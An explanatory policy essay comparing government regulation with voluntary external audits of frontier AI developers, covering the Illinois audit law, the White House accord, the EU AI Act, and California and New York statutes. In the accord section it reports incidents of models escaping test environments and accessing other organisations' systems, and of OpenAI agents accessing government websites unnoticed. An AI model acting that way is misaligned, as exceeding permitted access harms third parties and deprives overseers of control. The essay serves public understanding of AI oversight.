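# Regulation or Voluntary External Audit for the Largest AI Developers

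## What the choice is between regulation and voluntary audit

Regulation and voluntary external audit are two ways to hold the companies that build the most powerful AI to safety standards. Under regulation, a government writes duties into law and penalises companies that ignore them. Under voluntary audit, a company chooses to let an outside body examine its safety work. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that requires large AI developers to commission an independent audit every year. At the end of September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord in which they promised to bring in external auditors without being legally required to. The Illinois law covers companies based on their size, so the first question is how size relates to safety.

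### Frontier models, size and harm

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts by training the model on data. A frontier model is a general-purpose model near the most capable of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should check AI companies, counts a model as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best models across a wide range of capability tests. Under this definition, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because newer models overtake it.

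Legislators have mostly preferred a fixed number. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers general-purpose models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, a quantity usually called training compute. The heavier duties, including the yearly audit, apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California and New York use the same two figures, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), though New York also considers the cost of the computing.

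Safety depends on what a model can do, which neither figure measures directly, so Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability. They also explain why laws rarely do the same. Computing power, revenue and spending are imperfect proxies for capability, but they are easier for a regulator to administer, and a company can better predict whether the law will apply to it. A developer planning a training run can estimate how many operations it will take, but not how the finished model will score on a test of, say, biology, and it could always dispute the choice of test.

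Cost is another reason for sparing small companies. In comments on AI accountability to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) cites the estimate alongside the objection that such costs burden smaller businesses most. For a company above the Illinois revenue line, that is under 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, although a thorough audit of a frontier developer may well cost more than the audits the Chamber had in mind. A start-up facing the same bill might give up its product, a danger that Brundage and colleagues also raise.

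Lawmakers treat these lines as provisional. The European Commission can adjust its compute threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models, and can designate further models on other grounds, such as their capabilities or number of users. A separate bill pending in Illinois includes a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk too, and that the state may then need another law.

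The harms in question are extreme. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risk from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

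The European Union's AI Act uses a broader concept, systemic risk. This includes negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where these can spread at scale, according to Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. The White House accord is under 400 words long and lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). These differences affect what an auditor would examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but an auditor working to the Illinois definition would have no mandate to do so. None of these lists includes market power. Whether a few companies dominate the AI business, and how to respond if they do, is a question for competition policy.

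### Evaluation, verification, audit and regulation

Brundage and colleagues distinguish audits from evaluation and verification, though people use the word "audit" for almost any outside look at an AI system. They define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. For frontier developers, they also require the auditor to be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information.

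Suppose a developer is about to release a new model that might help someone make a chemical weapon. Testers ask the model expert-level chemistry questions and score its answers. They prefer to test a version with most of the safeguards switched off, because refusals would hide what the model knows. This is an evaluation. It produces a score, and the developer's own staff can carry it out.

The developer then publishes a claim that the model scored below the danger line in its safety framework, the document that explains how the company identifies, tests for and limits severe risks. Someone outside the company can verify this claim by using the questions, logs and scoring rules to check whether the logs yield the published score and whether the tested model was the one that went on sale. Even a correct score can mislead, because it will understate what the model knows if the tested version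 refused half the questions.

An audit also examines the company. The auditor would want to know who set the danger threshold, whether anybody moved it after seeing the result, whether the person who approved the release had the power to stop it, and whether a thief could copy the weights and strip out the safeguards. Testing a model with chemistry questions can't settle these matters, so Brundage and colleagues list approval emails, board minutes, staff interviews and records of computing use among the material an auditor may need. Auditing in their sense includes both of the other activities, since an auditor will often have to run tests and confirm claims.

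NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories agreed to work with an "independent external auditor", who would assess whether their internal controls were working. That is close to an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it. In December, however, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could read the later phrase as calling for little more than repeated tests of its models.

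Regulation, unlike all of these, consists of binding rules that a government enforces. The rules can have any content, such as a duty to publish a safety framework, report accidents or withdraw a product. Brundage and colleagues hold that AI safety needs standards, incentives for companies to follow them, and evidence that companies do follow them. A law can supply the standards and, through fines, the incentives. An audit supplies the evidence, but it needs a standard to measure against, which is partly why they describe auditing as a complement to regulation, not a replacement for it. Where no law sets a standard, the auditor uses the company's own policies or industry practice. If the company has promised only something trivial (their example is "we thought about safety before deploying this system"), the public learns very little from confirmation that it kept its promise.

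### Whether the law compels the check, and who does the checking

Whether the law requires a company to accept a check is a separate question from whether a public or private body does the checking, though arguments over "regulation or audit" tend to treat them as one. There are real examples of all four combinations.

| | A public body checks | A private body checks |
|---|---|---|
| **The law compels the check** | European Union: the AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act | Illinois: from 2028, large frontier developers must retain an independent auditor every year |
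| **The company may refuse the check** | United States: a government institute tests models before release, by agreement with their developers | United States: six companies have pledged in the White House accord to hire external auditors |

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, may evaluate a model to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks, and it can request access to source code, according to the summary in the Commission's *Article 92*. The consequences can go as far as recalling a model from the market, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Illinois also requires an examination, but a private firm that the developer selects and pays carries it out.

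In the lower row, the government institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The White House accord is in the last cell. Its signatories have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

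The four cases show that a government can have regulation without audits, audits without regulation, or both, so the two are not alternatives. The Illinois law requires AI developers to be audited. California and New York regulate the same class of developers but require no independent audit, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes. The White House accord provides for audits with no law behind them. An argument for audits is therefore not in itself an argument against regulation. The actual choice, shown by the two rows of the table, is whether a company may refuse the check.

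Brundage and colleagues observe that developers currently take part in evaluations voluntarily and have substantial power over the terms. An assessor who hopes to examine a developer's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and so perhaps to avoid findings that would damage the relationship. The same problem is milder in older fields of auditing because they have developed protections such as mandatory audits, standard terms and regulatory oversight. Voluntary audits also allow some developers to stay out. Those that agree to an audit bear its cost while their less careful rivals do not, and the public remains exposed to risks from the companies that declined. Mandatory audits address this gap in participation, at least among the companies a law covers. They do less to make auditors independent, since in Illinois, too, the auditor depends on the developer for its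 fee.

The distinction between the rows is also less sharp than it looks in a table. Companies don't have to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but one that signs and complies is legally presumed to conform with the AI Act, and signatories must undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. An insurer or a large customer might also insist on an audit. That audit would still be voluntary in the sense used here, because the developer could narrow or drop it without breaking the law.

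The choice between public and private auditors raises separate problems. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, who can pay higher salaries than a government agency and expand more quickly. They add that spreading authority among several bodies makes politically motivated investigations less likely. CAISI's renegotiated agreements are a little evidence for that worry, though a change of priorities is very different from a political investigation. Brundage and colleagues also concede that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, auditing can become rubber-stamping, as they say it did in finance before the 2008 crisis. These questions of competence and independence arise whether or not the law requires an audit.

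### Who holds which position

Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants binding rules enforced by government. He told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. NTIA cites similar views from the union federation AFL-CIO, which called voluntary evaluations insufficient, and from Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, which distrusted any regime that relies on voluntary compliance or hands key parts of the process to industry. That last objection could extend to private auditors required by law. The Trump administration favours voluntary external audit. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the president continues to oppose federal legislation and that nobody announced a means of enforcing the accord. The Illinois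 legislature supports audits required by law, and passed its bill by 52 votes to 5 in one chamber and 110 to 0 in the other, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The research organisation GovAI had also recommended mandatory audits to NTIA. The camps overlap. OpenAI told NTIA that voluntary commitments should suffice on matters such as testing before release, but later endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It then signed the White House accord, which allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

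## The case for binding rules enforced by government

The case for binding rules has four premises. Severe AI accidents mostly hurt people outside the company that causes them. A developer that pauses to check its work falls behind its competitors. A pledge doesn't bind companies that never sign it. And only a state can force a company to disclose information, fine it or stop a release. If all four hold, voluntary audits will leave some dangerous models unchecked. There is a serious objection to each premise, and some of these objections are stronger than others.

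### Who bears the harm

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. If a customer uses a model to help build a biological weapon, the victims have probably never dealt with the customer or the developer. The developer would lose sales and reputation, but it can't lose more than it owns, and the harm to others could exceed that amount. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on precautions than the public would want.

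Product liability can remedy an externality, as regulation can, by making the manufacturer of a defective product pay the people it injures. If courts made AI developers pay for all the harm they caused, the harm would no longer be external. Each company, knowing its own model better than a regulator does, could look for the cheapest effective precautions. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar" and still a White House adviser, argued in September 2026 that product liability should discipline AI companies, rather than an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks also thinks the danger is overstated, and said "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

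Liability works best when the injurer can pay and the victim can prove the cause, and a catastrophe may meet neither condition. A company worth $20 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for at most a fifth of it. Victims would also have to prove that the model made a difference to an attacker who used many other sources, while the developer holds the logs. Even a successful lawsuit would come only after people had died. Sacks's argument is much stronger for everyday harms, because the damages are affordable and courts can learn from many cases.

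A government can also have both binding rules and liability law. Europe has the AI Act, and Constantin notes that its strict product-liability rules, under which victims need not prove fault, start on 9 December 2026. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wants mandatory testing of frontier models before release and also plans a bill on AI companies' liability, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

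### What rivalry does to caution

Suppose two similarly strong developers each finish a model, and both would prefer that they each spend two months testing. If only one tests, it loses customers to the other. Each can foresee this, so both release early and skip tests that both wanted. This is a collective action problem, in which sensible individual choices leave everyone worse off. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has limited the case for government intervention to market failures such as this one.

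Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. They conclude that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race, as quoted in Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026). Political Wire adds that the builders may simply want rules that keep competitors out.

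Since executives may have such motives, what they do is better evidence than what they say. After training a model, Anthropic waits 14 days before letting it do research aimed at improving future models, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Amodei proposes that the law require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). As the argument predicts, the company would accept a longer wait if its rivals had to wait too. The difference could also have other explanations, since the legal wait would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and people who want a law may ask for more than they expect to get. Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment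 (how reliably the model behaves as its developer intends), so a leading company can sometimes stop for two months without any law.

Amodei's theory of a "Race to the Top", described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is a good objection to the premise that caution puts a company at a disadvantage. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves* (Saunders, 2026) reports a blunter objection from Sacks, who told Amodei in September to go ahead and slow down, since "you guys are the frontier", and to stop pretending to need anyone's permission.

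Sacks is right that no law stops a developer from slowing down. But a leader that slows alone may lose its lead, and Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top is weaker for a company that is behind. The Race to the Top also rewards only what outsiders can see. A recruit who reads a published safety policy can't easily find out that a team cut its tests from six weeks to two. The premise is therefore weaker than the two-developer story suggests. Competition discourages caution, especially caution that outsiders can't see, but doesn't rule it out.

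### Companies that never sign

Amodei writes that even if most frontier companies were completely safe, "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public. As an illustration, suppose six developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.9 per cent. If five of them sign and keep a pledge that cuts their risk to 0.1 per cent each, the total falls to about 1.5 per cent, and the sixth company accounts for two thirds of the remaining risk.

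So a pledge that most companies keep can help a lot, and the advantage of a law is that it can address what the pledge doesn't cover. That gap is probably larger than in the example, because the companies with the weakest safeguards have the most to lose by signing. Signatories may also break the pledge when keeping it becomes expensive. Roll Call reports that Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

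One objection to binding rules is that very few companies can build a frontier model, so voluntary commitments from a handful of them are nearly enough. When reporters asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." A stronger objection is that laws don't cover every developer either. Congress can't order a laboratory operating in China to test its models, and if American rules slow American companies, the least regulated developer may take the lead. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, describes AI development as an economic and ideological race with China.

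A law reaches further than a pledge. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever its offices are. For developers that never sell there, Amodei would add controls on chip exports, blocks on China's remote use of data centres, better protection for model weights and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. None of these is a safety rule for developers, and the need for them implies that domestic regulation covers domestic companies well but foreign ones only in part. A voluntary American pledge has the same gap abroad, and American companies can also decline to sign it.

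### Powers that only a state has

An auditor who asks for internal emails depends on the company's consent, unless a law penalises refusal. Private parties have some leverage. A bank can refuse to buy a model without seeing test results, and an insurer can raise the developer's premium or decline to cover it. But the bank is protecting itself and its customers, and the insurer is concerned with the claims it might have to pay, so neither has much reason to bargain on behalf of strangers who might die in an epidemic. They also can't keep a model off the market if other customers still want it.

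The more worrying objection is that governments may use these powers badly. An official who can block a model for safety reasons can also block it to punish a company that has annoyed the president. Officials can also demand secret information and then fail to understand it. Cruz complained that a recent Senate bill would give too much authority to a new safety board and the Commerce Department, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges".

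This is mostly an argument about how to design the powers. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a "well-defined administrative process", so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret judgements. In Europe, a company that the Commission fines under the AI Act can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. Courts can do less about a regulator's lack of expertise. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that there must be "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Without that expertise, a regulator can compel companies to disclose information and still learn little from it.

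### A worked example of the incentives

The first premise and the last fit together in a simple model. A developer is deciding whether to commission an audit. The audit costs *c* in fees and delay, and returns *b* in trust and extra sales. If the developer skips it, the regulator finds out with probability *q* and imposes a fine *p*, so the expected fine is *q* times *p*. The developer does best by having the audit when

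*b* + *qp* ≥ *c*.

Suppose an audit costs a developer $20 million and returns it $5 million. The audit also spares other people $100 million of expected harm, for instance by cutting the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. Without a fine for skipping the audit, the developer would lose $15 million by doing it, so the developer would skip it. Society as a whole, including the developer, would have gained $5 million plus $100 million minus $20 million, or $85 million.

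The expected fine has to reach $15 million to change the decision. The table shows three penalties for a developer with an annual turnover of $10 billion. The first is $1 million, the maximum for a single violation in California. The second is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, the main ceiling in the EU's AI Act. The third is at least $1 million a day, from a bill that Hawley introduced in 2025 to require federal review of the most powerful models, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

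| Penalty for skipping the audit | Chance of detection | Expected fine | *b* + *qp* | Does the developer have the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | $5 million | No |
| $1 million | 100% | $1 million | $6 million | No |
| 3% of turnover ($300 million) | 5% | $15 million | $20 million | Yes, just |
| $1 million a day for a year ($365 million) | 5% | $18.25 million | $23.25 million | Yes |

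The $1 million fine would not deter a developer from skipping the audit even if detection were certain, because the fine costs less than the audit. A fine tied to turnover works here because the company's revenue is large. For a developer with $500 million of revenue, a 3 per cent fine is only $15 million, and the regulator would have to catch every violation for it to deter. The actual penalties apply to various breaches of each law rather than to a skipped audit, so this comparison covers only the size of the fines.

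The model leaves out several things that would make a developer more careful. A company that skipped an audit might lose a lawsuit because of it, so it would include the expected damages in its calculation. An order to stop selling can cost more than a fine. A developer with $10 billion of annual turnover has sales of about $27 million a day, so a 5 per cent chance of an 11-day suspension costs it as much in expected sales as the European fine. Penalties for repeated violations can also accumulate, and a regulator will watch a known offender more closely, which raises *q*.

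Competition affects the cost of an audit, *c*, because much of that cost may be the business that competitors win during the delay. If this lost business accounts for $12 million of the $20 million, and the law makes every competitor wait as well, the cost falls to $8 million. The audit then costs the developer only $3 million more than the developer gains from it. So a law can work partly by lowering the cost of an audit, which a fine on a single company would not do.

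Nobody can measure the harm prevented by auditing a frontier developer nearly as precisely as the example's $100 million figure implies. If the true figure were $10 million, the audit would leave society $5 million worse off, but a large enough fine would still force the developer to pay for it. The example therefore supports heavy penalties only if one already believes that the harm is large and that the audit would reduce it.

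### What the EU, California and New York require

Three laws already place duties on large developers. The European one goes furthest. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, a class that the Act identifies mainly by training compute. The provider of such a model must:

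1. notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will;
2. evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
3. assess and mitigate the systemic risks that it finds;
4. report serious incidents without undue delay;
5. protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against theft and attack.

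These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents and require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or recall the model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, defined by the same compute and revenue figures as in Illinois, to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and whether it uses outside assessors. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks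 from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents to that office. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents, but they must report much faster than California requires. They must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which oversees the law.

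| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| **Who can seek or impose penalties** | European Commission | State attorney general, through the courts | State attorney general, through the courts |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

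The third European duty, to mitigate systemic risk, has no counterpart in either state. The Act imposes this duty without defining how much risk is acceptable. In California, the company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and the law requires it to describe them. It can later raise a threshold if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 by honestly publishing a weak framework and following it. Neither state requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

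New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill in 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The version the legislature later agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

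The state laws still do more than require paperwork. SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable for as long as the company keeps it in the framework. Incident reports and whistleblower protections also raise *q*, the chance in the worked example that somebody finds out. But the fine is so small that better detection changes the company's calculation very little. Even Anthropic, which the laws cover, regards them as incomplete. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal framework that would add regular reports on a developer's overall risk and at least one qualified independent evaluator.

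### Attempts at a federal law

No federal statute imposes comparable duties, and one attempt to pass one failed on 29 September 2026, the day the White House released its accord. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected, according to Roll Call. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) gives the same account, citing Warner's office, and explains that a request for unanimous consent fails if any senator objects. The Senate did not vote on the bill's merits, and Warner can bring it back.

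The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. Developers would have had 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Unlike the two state laws, the bill would have let a public body decide what counts as adequate protection.

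Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He also wanted federal standards to deal with what he called a "patchwork" of state laws. Earlier that month, Senate negotiators had drafted a text that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bipartisan talks had stalled by the day of Cruz's objection, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Some Republicans were evidently willing to discuss a power to stop releases, and the disagreement was at least partly about who should hold that power and what would happen to state laws.

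Amodei published his own outline on 30 November. It has five elements:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. It would have to disclose serious incidents, and would share the most sensitive details only with independent evaluators or regulators.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test every frontier model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
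3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
4. **A speed limit.** A model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to improve later models until a waiting period had passed. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human involvement.
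5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The first four go well beyond SB 53 because they cover what happens inside a company before it sells anything. A model that can escape control or speed up the development of its successor may be dangerous long before release, so a duty to publish a report at launch may come too late. The fifth is the vaguest and probably the hardest to write into law, since a legislature would need a way to measure how fast capabilities are advancing. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

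*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the outline had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". AIAIAI.FYI reports that Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that the industry would shape regulation to serve itself. The charge raises a fair question about Anthropic's commercial interest, but it doesn't answer the argument about a single defecting company. Sacks had been more specific in October about a separate bill that Anthropic had drafted, writing that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that its compute threshold would eventually catch much smaller ones, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In that case, at least, he objected more to the reach of the rules than to having rules at all.

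Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI legislation a top priority. Cohen expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a federal law would need many Republican votes. Cohen thinks a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely.

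## The case for voluntary external audit

Congress has yet to agree on who should have the power to block a model, but six companies have already promised to hire auditors. People who favour voluntary audit see not having to wait for a law as its main advantage. They argue that developers and specialist auditors understand frontier models better than legislators do. Methods for testing the models go out of date faster than statutes, and a pledge is easy to change if it proves wrong, whereas a law written too early could make a mistake hard to correct. They also expect customers, investors and insurers to prefer companies with good audits, which would give developers a reason to keep their promises even without the threat of a fine.

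The Trump administration holds this view and adds a concern about cost. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the White House released the accord. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House criticizes "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead" and the cost of complying with varying state laws. The administration has also proposed a national policy framework with no new regulatory bodies, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). The framework would override state AI laws, which would take an act of Congress, so the administration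 does want a federal law, but one that would restrict the states more than the developers.

Outside the government, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes new regulation, but still found other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

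### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence in general. Londoño and Duball call the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, the AI business of SpaceX.

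Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft had already agreed to let CAISI, the government's testing institute, evaluate its models before release, so a company that stays out of the accord may still accept other outside checks.

The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

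1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls are operating as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
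4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a model gets onto the internet during a test and logs in to another company's server. The internal controls should raise an alarm. The internal team would check beforehand that the alarm works during tests as well as after release. The external auditor might stage a similar escape to see whether anyone notices, and the board committee would ask for proof that the company had fixed the problem. Anthropic has reported four similar cases, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

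The design resembles the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. Directors and auditors already know how to work within this structure, which helps explain how the companies could agree on it quickly. In the United States, federal law requires listed companies to have an outside audit and an independent audit committee, but the accord's signatories have adopted the structure voluntarily.

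Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him as calling the accord "almost like a constitution". Zuckerberg was more modest, saying that "this is a start" and that the companies might do more later, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). His description fits the text better, since the signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense. Someone can therefore support the accord without permanently opposing regulation. On this view, the companies should try out several kinds of audit first, and legislators can later require whatever has worked.

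### What developers and auditors know

To require a safety test, a legislator has to decide what a good test is. A developer's staff are much better informed for that decision, because they know how hard they tried to draw a dangerous answer out of the model and which of their monitors failed last month. A specialist auditor may have worked for several developers and can apply at one company what it learned at another. Legislators mostly depend on what developers and auditors choose to tell them.

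The accord is some evidence for this argument. Mascellino connects its language on hacking to the recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. News of Meta's incident came in early August, so the drafters took less than two months to respond to it. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk also covers cyberattacks by AI, but only those that could cause mass casualties or enormous damage. An incident in which a model gets into another company's server would normally fall far below that threshold, even though it may be an early sign that the developer can't control its models. The accord, a short text that the companies helped to write, therefore covers more on this point than the detailed statute does.

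However, a developer can know how to build a model without knowing what it is doing. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. Görgen, a critic of the accord, adds that the company did not notice at first. That is a reason to bring in outsiders, and it weakens the claim that developers are best placed to judge their own controls.

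Developers' knowledge also creates a problem when they write the rules. Stan cites reports that Zuckerberg drafted the accord. An executive who knows which commitments would be easy to keep can choose those and leave out the harder ones. Expertise is a strong reason to have specialists design and carry out the tests, but it doesn't justify letting a company refuse them, because a law could require an audit and leave the methods to specialists.

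### How fast a pledge can start

According to a source quoted by Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before the signing. If so, the pact went from idea to signed document in about a week. Its signatories have promised to hire auditors at least a year before Illinois's duty to retain one begins in 2028.

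The document that Trump and the executives signed gave no dates, however. Those came nine weeks later, on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The White House published the following deadlines, which Stan lists:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
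| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
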